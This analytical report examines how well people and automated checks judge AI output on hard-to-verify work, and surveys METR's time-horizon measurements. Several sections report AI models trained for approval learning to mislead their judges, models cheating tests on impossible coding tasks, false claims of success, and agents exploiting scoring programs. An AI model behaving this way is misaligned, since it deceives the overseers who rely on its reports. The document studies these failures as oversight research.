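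None of these experiments tests a domain that nobody can judge. Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so success on them doesn't show that it would still be right where human judgement fails. The items are also short, such as a photograph, a product review, an exam question or a pair of replies. Moving from invoice fixes to a five-year research strategy would change the subject, lengthen the tasks and slow the feedback. The methods of Jeon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues need unlabelled examples from the new domain, so they can't help with novel tasks.

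The supervisors in Jeon and colleagues' experiments suggest that a company could treat rising disagreement between reviewers as a warning sign, even without knowing any right answers. If one reviewer is right on 50 percent of the cases in a new domain and another on 40 percent, they must give different verdicts on at least a tenth of them. If reviewers disagreed much more often after moving from invoice fixes to payment databases, the company would therefore have a reason to distrust their labels. Steady agreement would be a weaker reason to trust them, because reviewers who all miss the same fault also agree.

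## Studies of human judges on hard-to-check work

Suppose people judge 100 outputs on easy tasks, and 80 of the outputs are right. If the judges accept 95 percent of the right outputs and 10 percent of the wrong ones, they accept 76 right outputs and 2 wrong ones, so about 97 percent of the accepted work is right. Now suppose they judge 100 outputs on hard tasks, and 40 are right. If they accept 80 percent of the right outputs and 50 percent of the wrong ones, they accept 32 right outputs and 30 wrong ones, so about 52 percent of the accepted work is right.

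Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *a* for the share of right outputs that the judges accept, and *f* for the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Then

odds that an accepted output is right = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *a*/*f*

These odds are 38 to 1 on the easy tasks and about 1 to 1 on the hard ones. The ratio *a*/*f*, which measures how informative an approval is, is 9.5 on the easy tasks and 1.6 on the hard ones. At 1, an approval would carry no information. If only the judges or only the model's work got worse, about 86 percent of the accepted work would still be right. On the hard tasks both get worse, so the figure drops to 52 percent. A company that counted only approvals would see them fall from 78 to 62 per 100 and would not know that about half of the 62 were wrong.

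### How often people approve wrong work

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, put people in the position of a judge who can follow an argument but can't check it. They showed high-school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict. One group saw only the answers, and four other groups also saw some kind of explanation. The published figures imply these percentages:

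| What the judges saw | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61 | 53 | 53 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65 | 52 | 55 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76 | 55 | 58 |
| An argument for the answer | 75 | 58 | 56 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68 | 47 | 59 |

In every group, a judge's approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. The full reasoning raised approval of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2, and judges who saw it gave correct verdicts exactly as often as judges who saw arguments on both sides. These figures don't clearly support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. With 25 people in each group and about 200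 verdicts, a five-point difference between groups could easily be chance.

Even experts can miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each rating. The experts let 90 percent of the correct ratings and 56 percent of the planted errors pass, so *a*/*f* was 1.6, the same as for the hard tasks in the opening example. They caught 55 percent of the errors that were off by four points but only 29 percent of those off by two. Experts who noticed an error did not necessarily act on it, since they revised their own ratings 21 percent of the time when the AI system's rating was wrong and 17 percent when it was right.

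Long tasks are harder to judge because the judge sees only part of the work. *OSReward* (2026) tested how well AI models judge whether an agent has finished a task on a computer. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76 to 57 percent and the false approval rate rose from 20 to 37 percent, because the last five screenshots could not confirm that the whole task was complete. People who check agents have a similar problem. In Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues' *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart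 held only two.

The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before. People who approved a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Each study had only twelve participants, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

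### What training for approval does to the judges

In those studies, the model had finished training before the judges saw its work. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how well judges evaluate the work of a model trained to win human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, small for the time, and had people judge their outputs before and after training. In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The judges, 35 experienced readers, could consult the story but had only three minutes per question, far too little to read it all. In the second task, the model wrote short programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each one and could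 run their own tests. In a pilot study, such judges had written two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34.

| | Reading, reward model trained on this task | Reading, reward model trained on chat preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
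| False approval rate before training (percent) | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| False approval rate after training (percent) | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |
| Wrong verdicts before training (percent) | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Wrong verdicts after training (percent) | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |

Training raised approval in every case, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first column, the judges did worse than chance after training. If 40 percent of programs are right and judges accept 80 percent of those, the rise in the false approval rate for programming would cut the share of accepted programs that are right from 64 to 53 percent.

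The judges worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs as on the untrained one's, spending slightly longer on them (558 against 540 seconds) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from what the reward left out, not from reinforcement learning itself.

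Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the model saw only the first few hundred words of each story, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases that part did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward models did not see the story. When the model lacked the information it needed, it could only learn to sound convincing, because its reward did not depend on finding the right answer.

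Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings (the middle column) with a newer model that reasoned before answering and with full stories for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so part of the original pattern depended on the old model or on other details. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where about 30 percent of the problem descriptions had lost their endings, but they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

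Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*. They said that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person with no time to check it. The critics are right that a careful developer wouldn't do this with reading questions, and later papers that cite the study as an example of ordinary training, as Canavan and colleagues do, rely on it too heavily. On an uncheckable task, though, the checker normally lacks the decisive information. The important experiment would give the model the full story and the checker none of it, so that the model could find the truth but would gain nothing by telling it. The original study withheld the story from both and the rerun gave it to both, so neither shows how such a model would behave.

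### When the automatic check is the weaker one

Human judges are sometimes a stronger check than tests. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, counts a code change as a success if it passes a set of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared these test results with human judgments in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

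The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate scores 50 percent. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after the correction, and 35 points lower without it.

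Some rejected changes had poor style or broke the project's conventions. Others damaged unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem, so in these cases incorrect work had passed the tests. Correct solutions can also fail, because test writers were often checking for one particular solution, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. METR checked 27 problems for this and found it in only one.

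METR stresses that the study does not show that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because they could not get comments and try again, as a human programmer normally would. The maintainers also had to judge without the projects' usual automatic checks, and they knew that the changes had passed some tests. There is weak evidence that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was widening by about 10 points a year, but this trend mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model of each period.

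These changes averaged about 17 lines, short enough for a maintainer to read carefully. Nobody has shown that maintainers would still be the stronger check on a much larger change, such as replacing a database. Even on these short changes, maintainers rejected almost a third of the work their own projects had accepted, so one maintainer's judgment is a noisy label.

### The errors that survive training

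Training against any checker removes the errors that the checker catches and leaves the rest. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that the errors remaining in a model's research will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They acknowledge that human research also contains errors and that human researchers also write for approval, but say that training optimises a model's research for approval much more strongly. On tasks where human verdicts are systematically flawed, approval then becomes more misleading as training continues.

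Invented numbers help test the argument. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct output and catches nine in ten obvious errors but only one in ten subtle ones. Of 100 outputs before training, 60 are correct, 30 contain an obvious error and 10 contain a subtle one. Training then removes 24 of the obvious errors in one of two ways.

| | Before training | Training corrects the obvious errors | Training turns them into subtle errors |
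|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 60 | 84 | 60 |
| Obvious errors | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtle errors | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| Outputs approved | 72 | 94 | 91 |
| False approval rate (percent) | 30 | 60 | 78 |
| Approved outputs that are right (percent) | 83 | 90 | 66 |

In both cases, subtle errors make up a larger share of the total, as Bowkis and colleagues say, and the false approval rate at least doubles. That alone isn't alarming, because approved work improves if training corrects the obvious errors. The danger is the case in the last column, where the model learns to disguise errors instead of avoiding them. A developer who sees only approvals would struggle to tell the two cases apart, since they differ by 3 approvals in 100.

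Training can either correct a model's errors or disguise them. Both earn the same reward, just as the same labels fit both "correct" and "looks correct to the checker", so the outcome depends on which is easier for the model to learn. The programming result of Wen and colleagues resembles the last column, since approval rose by 14 points and correctness barely changed. The rerun with full stories resembles the middle column, but its reward model could check answers against the story. If a task is too hard for the model to do well, it can gain more approval only by disguising its errors, so the last column becomes more likely as tasks get harder.

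As evidence that current models already err in this way, Bowkis and colleagues cite two rates from coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The Opus 4.7 rate comes from an Anthropic table reproduced in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also cheated 45 percent of the time. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rate to 12.5 percent for Opus 4.7, but only to 37.5 percent for Opus 4.6. The evaluator Apollo Research measured the GPT-5.5 rate and had found 7 percent for GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

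These rates show that models often present failed work as finished, and that newer versions did not reliably do this less often. They don't show that reviewers miss the false reports, because the experimenters knew the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. Their conclusion depends on the errors getting harder to catch, and the best direct evidence for that is still the 2024 programming experiment.

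They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. In their example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Volume may add to the problem, since reviewers with too much to read will read faster. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on five areas of theoretical research for a few weeks, and estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months. They had checked only part of the output and found no major scientific error in that part.

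### Better judges, more time, more reviewers and audits

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to improve human judgement, including selecting and training judges carefully, using displays that highlight an agent's important decisions, and having reviewers deliberate in a structured way. They expect these to be insufficient because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They don't measure how much each would help, but other studies give some idea.

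**Expert judges.** Some experts are very hard to fool, even with proofs that look professional. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 of these proofs, leaving out the weakest system's attempts. The referees found errors in 13 of the 16.

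However, experts can misjudge work outside their specialty. For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians graded AI solutions to research-level problems from 0 to 3. Pairs of graders gave the same grade 56 percent of the time and grades within one point of each other 90 percent of the time. Some graders marked a solution wrong because they didn't know that a theorem it cited existed. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, tried to avoid this by matching 48 graders to the fields in which they publish. It assigned two graders to each problem where possible and a third to settle disputes. The grading took over 1,000 hours, which may be acceptable for a benchmark but not for the many thousands of outputs in a training run.

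**Longer review.** The correct answers to the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' study came from three to five people who had no time limit, so longer review clearly works for those questions. None of the studies in this section gave the same judges different amounts of time on the same outputs, so it is unclear how quickly the false approval rate falls as time increases. More time won't help with some errors. For example, a reviewer who spends a month on a new payment database still can't see a fault that appears only under next year's load.

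For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. This is encouraging, although Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when reviewers pool their objections. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from a paper. People checking a literature review also have trouble noticing missing papers.

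A panel of reviewers helps less when its members tend to make the same mistakes. If any two reviewers' errors have correlation ρ, the average verdict of *n* reviewers is as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.4, nine reviewers are equivalent to about two independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.5. Training for approval probably makes this worse, since the errors that survive are those that most reviewers miss.

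A company could let ordinary reviewers judge everything and have its best people carefully examine a random sample of the approved work. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows that a small audit can reveal gaps in an answer key. An AI judge seemed to raise many false alarms, and people examined 25 of them. None was a real false alarm, and in 22 cases the judge had found a different error that the key did not list.

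The true rate of false alarms can be above zero even when an audit of 25 cases finds none. If the rate were 12 percent, such an audit would still find none about 4 percent of the time. The usual rule of thumb is that *n* cases without a failure put the rate below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 percent of approved changes are flawed, the software company would therefore have to audit 300 of them and find no flaw. That is feasible for invoice fixes, but if each audit of a database replacement takes a senior engineer three months, 300 audits would take 75 years of work.

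An audit also underestimates the error rate if the auditor misses errors. In the hard tasks of the opening example, 30 of 62 approved outputs are wrong. In a random sample of 25, an auditor who catches every error would find about 12 wrong outputs, but one who catches half of them would find about 6 and report that about a quarter of the approved work is wrong.

### Errors that no one has found

To compute a false approval rate, researchers must know which outputs are wrong. Palod and colleagues used an exam's answer key, Wen and colleagues used test suites and the verdicts of untimed readers, and *EduPanel* and Litvak's study used errors that the experimenters had planted. Planted errors include only those that the experimenters thought of. Litvak says that nobody knows how they compare with the errors in real papers, and they may be even less like the errors that a model makes after long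 training for approval.

Researchers who instead rely on a stronger judge, as METR did with its maintainers, inherit that judge's mistakes. The mathematicians who refereed the 16 proofs found 24 errors, but any of the proofs could contain another error that every referee missed.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Similarly, two reviewers can estimate the number of errors in a report. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10/6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. But the calculation assumes that each reviewer's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If there are errors that neither reviewer can find, the estimate is too low. An estimate from any two of Litvak's systems would have left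 out the seven deletions, because none of the systems could find them.

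## Measurements of AI on long tasks

AI judges of computer work approved wrong results nearly twice as often on long runs as on short ones. This fits a simple account in which people can check short work but not long work. Length is also the easiest of the five differences to measure, and METR's time horizon measures it in hours of human work. If length is the main difference, the time horizon shows how far AI systems have advanced towards tasks that nobody can check.

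### Why length could matter

Errors compound over long tasks, as they may have done on the longer Sokoban puzzles. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents? (2025)* considers whether an agent's chance of success decays exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about one in a thousand ten-hour tasks. This would happen if, in every minute of work, the agent had the same small chance of making a mistake that makes it fail the task.

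AI agents fail less randomly than they would if each attempt at a task had the same independent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon METR first put at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally gives an agent six attempts at a task. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3 percent of the time. So a two-hour task seems to contain some obstacle that the agent either can or can't overcome, and longer tasks are more likely to contain one.

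Review also takes longer as the work grows. If review always took 27 percent as long as the work, as in *GDPval*, reviewing a 40-hour task would take 11 hours and reviewing six months of work would take almost seven weeks. The percentage probably rises with length when the parts of a task interact, because the number of pairs that can conflict grows faster than the number of parts, from 45 pairs among 10 parts to 79,800 among 400.

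The results of long projects tend to arrive late. For example, faults in a new payment database may appear only under the next year's load. Long tasks also take longer to review. At the ratio of review time to task time in *GDPval*, 1,000 hours of expert review would label about 3,700 one-hour tasks but only about 90 forty-hour tasks. A model would therefore learn from few long examples even if people could judge them perfectly. In the earlier example of reviewers with a time limit, the longest tasks had no labelled task of similar length.

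### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), at METR, introduced the time horizon, usually stated for a 50 percent chance of success. To calculate it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to do each task as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

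Suppose four people attempt a task. Three finish it, in 2, 4 and 8 hours, and the fourth gives up after 6 hours. METR leaves out the failed attempt and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time, which here is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, or 4 hours. An agent then attempts the task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

After repeating this for all the tasks, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time *t*:

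*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The fitting procedure chooses *h* and *k* to match the agent's results as closely as possible. At *t* = *h* the formula gives exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The value of *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
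|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success (percent) | 94 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 6 |

The 50 percent time horizon is 4 hours and the 80 percent time horizon is 1 hour.

Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results at one task length affect the estimate at another. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60 percent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet had a time horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. The essay warns against drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples.

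An agent's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people, so an agent with a time horizon of 4 hours may need less than an hour for a task of that length. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

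The human times are also for people who are new to the project, such as a recently hired employee. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would usually be faster, so an 8-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### From one hour to one week

Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

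In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. It also removed or repaired some tasks that confused people or that agents could pass without doing the work. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent to more than three and a half hours. As a result, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 days for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

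METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The revision includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

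At a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the rate in the 2025 paper. Press reports compare the new figure with a doubling time of four months, which is METR's January estimate for models since 2023, not its original one. The new figure lies between the two January estimates, so it continues the fast trend of the last few years without accelerating it further.

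### Few tasks at the long end

The measurements become less reliable as the tasks get longer. Of the 228 tasks in METR's January collection, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the other 26. The estimates may be good, but they rely on the kind of judgement that the method was designed to replace. If METR systematically overestimates how long the longest tasks take, progress will look faster than it is, because only the newest models can do them.

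Having few long tasks also widens the error margins. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the estimate of a model's time horizon depends most on the tasks it completes about half the time. For Opus 4.6, these were the long tasks, and the collection had hardly any. The interval extended further above the estimate than below it because few tasks were hard enough to show what the model could not do.

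In May 2026, METR added a version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November revision addresses this with longer tasks, but timing people on those is expensive. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail. A new model might well solve most of the tasks before the timing was finished.

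The difficulty of collecting labels for long tasks limits testing as well as training. For a task that takes people three years, METR would need professionals willing to spend three years on it.

### Human time and difficulty for AI

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 used METR's data to examine how well human time measures a task's difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) covered the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the pattern of AI successes and failures, much as Kordi and colleagues did for exam questions. They then fitted a flexible curve to these estimates.

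The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a model's time horizon from 4 to 15 minutes, while an equal improvement elsewhere on the scale moves it much less. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. The new curves predicted success on tasks held out of the fitting better than METR's method did, mostly because they gave better estimates for systems with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

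The flat stretch is now far below the time horizons of frontier models, but nobody knows whether the curve has others at greater lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the difficulty of new, longer tasks should follow a straight line. If difficulty hardly rises between one-week and one-month tasks, time horizons will grow quickly through that range without much improvement in the models, whereas a steep rise would make steady improvement look like stagnation.

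They also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published time horizons, and fitted them better than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at this set of software tasks, expressed in hours. That makes it a good record of progress but weaker evidence about task length in particular.

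The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), adjusts the human times to account for failed attempts. In the four-person example, one person gave up after 6 hours, so the task can take longer than that. If that person would have needed 12 hours, the geometric mean of all four times is 5.3 hours instead of 4, and any agent that completes the task half the time gets credit for longer work. Counting failures in METR's data raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

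The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look shorter by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that could change the slope and that the public data can't rule out. Those professionals' faster times would make hard tasks look shorter than they are, which would make progress look slower.

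These corrections are small compared with the differences in time horizon between kinds of work. According to a note on the measure's limits that METR (2026) published in January, time horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but those for computer tasks that rely on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes. For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person doesn't predict well whether an AI system will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships for video understanding and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR's note mentions a set of paid freelance programming jobs in which a job's price, a rough guide to its length, did not predict whether a model could do it.

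### Tasks that call for judgement

The November revision also tested models on work without clear, fast feedback. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring arguments.

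A person can read an argument of a few pages and score it in less than an hour. Models of the same period could finish software tasks that take a person a week, so task length does not explain their difficulty with scoring arguments.

But two kinds of task are a small sample, and both differ from software in more than feedback. Philosophical arguments are judged by other people, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with the people who set the standard, even where it was right. METR's researchers scored the evaluation designs themselves. The result is strong evidence that the designs were of little use to these researchers, who are the people who would use them. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work.

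Experts could judge both tasks, so neither was strictly uncheckable, but no check was cheap and fast enough to supply the thousands of scores that reinforcement learning needs.

### Length or feedback

A rival explanation attributes the divide mostly to feedback rather than length. A computer can check a program translation that takes an engineer a year, but nobody can test even a short page on company culture. On this view, length seems to matter only because most long tasks people think of also have slow or unclear feedback.

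| | Fast, clear feedback | Slow or unclear feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | Write a function that passes its tests | Score a philosophical argument |
| Long task | Translate a large program and compare outputs | Choose a five-year research strategy |

The time horizon measures progress on tasks that are easy to check. All the tasks in METR's original collection had automatic scoring, and its page describes them as self-contained and well specified, unlike most real jobs. There is much less evidence about tasks that are hard to check, but it favours the feedback account, because models that did a week's work on easily checked tasks fell short of people on short tasks that are hard to check. The research group Epoch AI found a similar division when it looked for acceleration in AI progress. The three measures that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a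 program can easily verify an answer, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

METR explained in a January note why a test collection is likely to favour the left-hand column. Developers can also train on any task that a program can grade, and they do so heavily. A benchmark designer who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate real performance therefore has to build more realistic ones than the AI companies do, which is hard.

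Critics argue that the result misleads people about real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people widely share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that tests a machine can mark favor clearly defined tasks and leave out the messiness of real jobs. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation for 1 September 2026 gave an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

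The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The 26.7 hours come from converting another index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR's units, not from a measurement by METR. An 80 percent time horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, such as requests that rest on a mistake. On the curve with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1, the 80 percent time horizon is one hour if every request is possible. If 15 percent of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which it does only up to 15 minutes. If 20 percent are impossible, the 80 percent time horizon is zero, however capable the agent is. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the analysis.

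Even so, a large gap remains at the 50 percent level, where impossible tasks matter less. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. That suggests a time horizon of perhaps three hours in OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. OpenAI's researchers work with large existing codebases and requirements that nobody has fully written down. METR has long said that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running tests, and its study of code maintainers found the same.

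OpenAI's figures also suggest that good feedback alone doesn't explain how well models do a task. The agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Programmers can usually test inference code quickly by comparing its outputs and timing it. Models are also poor at making coffee, which gives fast, clear feedback. Good feedback makes it possible to train a model on a task and check its work, but the model still needs enough practice and ability to do the task.

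Length also matters within the left-hand column, because a larger piece of work leaves more room for faults that the automatic tests miss. Besides using scoring programs, METR searches agents' attempts for signs that they passed by exploiting the test, and several people then check the suspicious ones. Longer attempts take these people more time to check.

Feedback also determines which time horizon matters to a user. An agent that succeeds half the time is useful to a company that can check the result, because the company can discard the failures and run the agent again. If the company can't check, it has to accept the failures too. According to METR's note, some tasks that are hard to verify therefore need a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. Under the curve with *k* = 1, an agent with a 50 percent time horizon of 40 hours reaches 98 percent only on tasks of up to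 about 49 minutes.

That figure is only an illustration, because no one can measure reliability at this level on long tasks. The note estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

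## Observations of AI on new research problems

METR can score a week-long software task because somebody wrote the scoring program before any agent attempted the task. An open research problem has no known answer on which to base such a program, but many of the research results that AI systems produced in 2026 were in a form that a computer could check completely.

A problem is new to a model if its training data contained no solution, and new to everyone if no person has solved it either. An answer can also rest on concepts that people lack, so that they could not follow even the full argument. This last kind of novelty makes checking much harder than the other two do. A specialist can still judge a model's attempt to invent a method that was published after the model's training data ended. The factors of RSA-896 were unknown until September 2026, but one multiplication confirms them.

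### New answers that a computer can check

In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can focus very sharply only for short times, so the focusing at a typical moment is much weaker than at its peak. Mathematicians proved this local smoothing conjecture in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key step was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI announced two other results on the same day. Lean also checked one of them, the disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast computers can solve logic problems. For the other, a mathematical construction of the theory of the strong nuclear force, OpenAI relied on physicists to review the argument.

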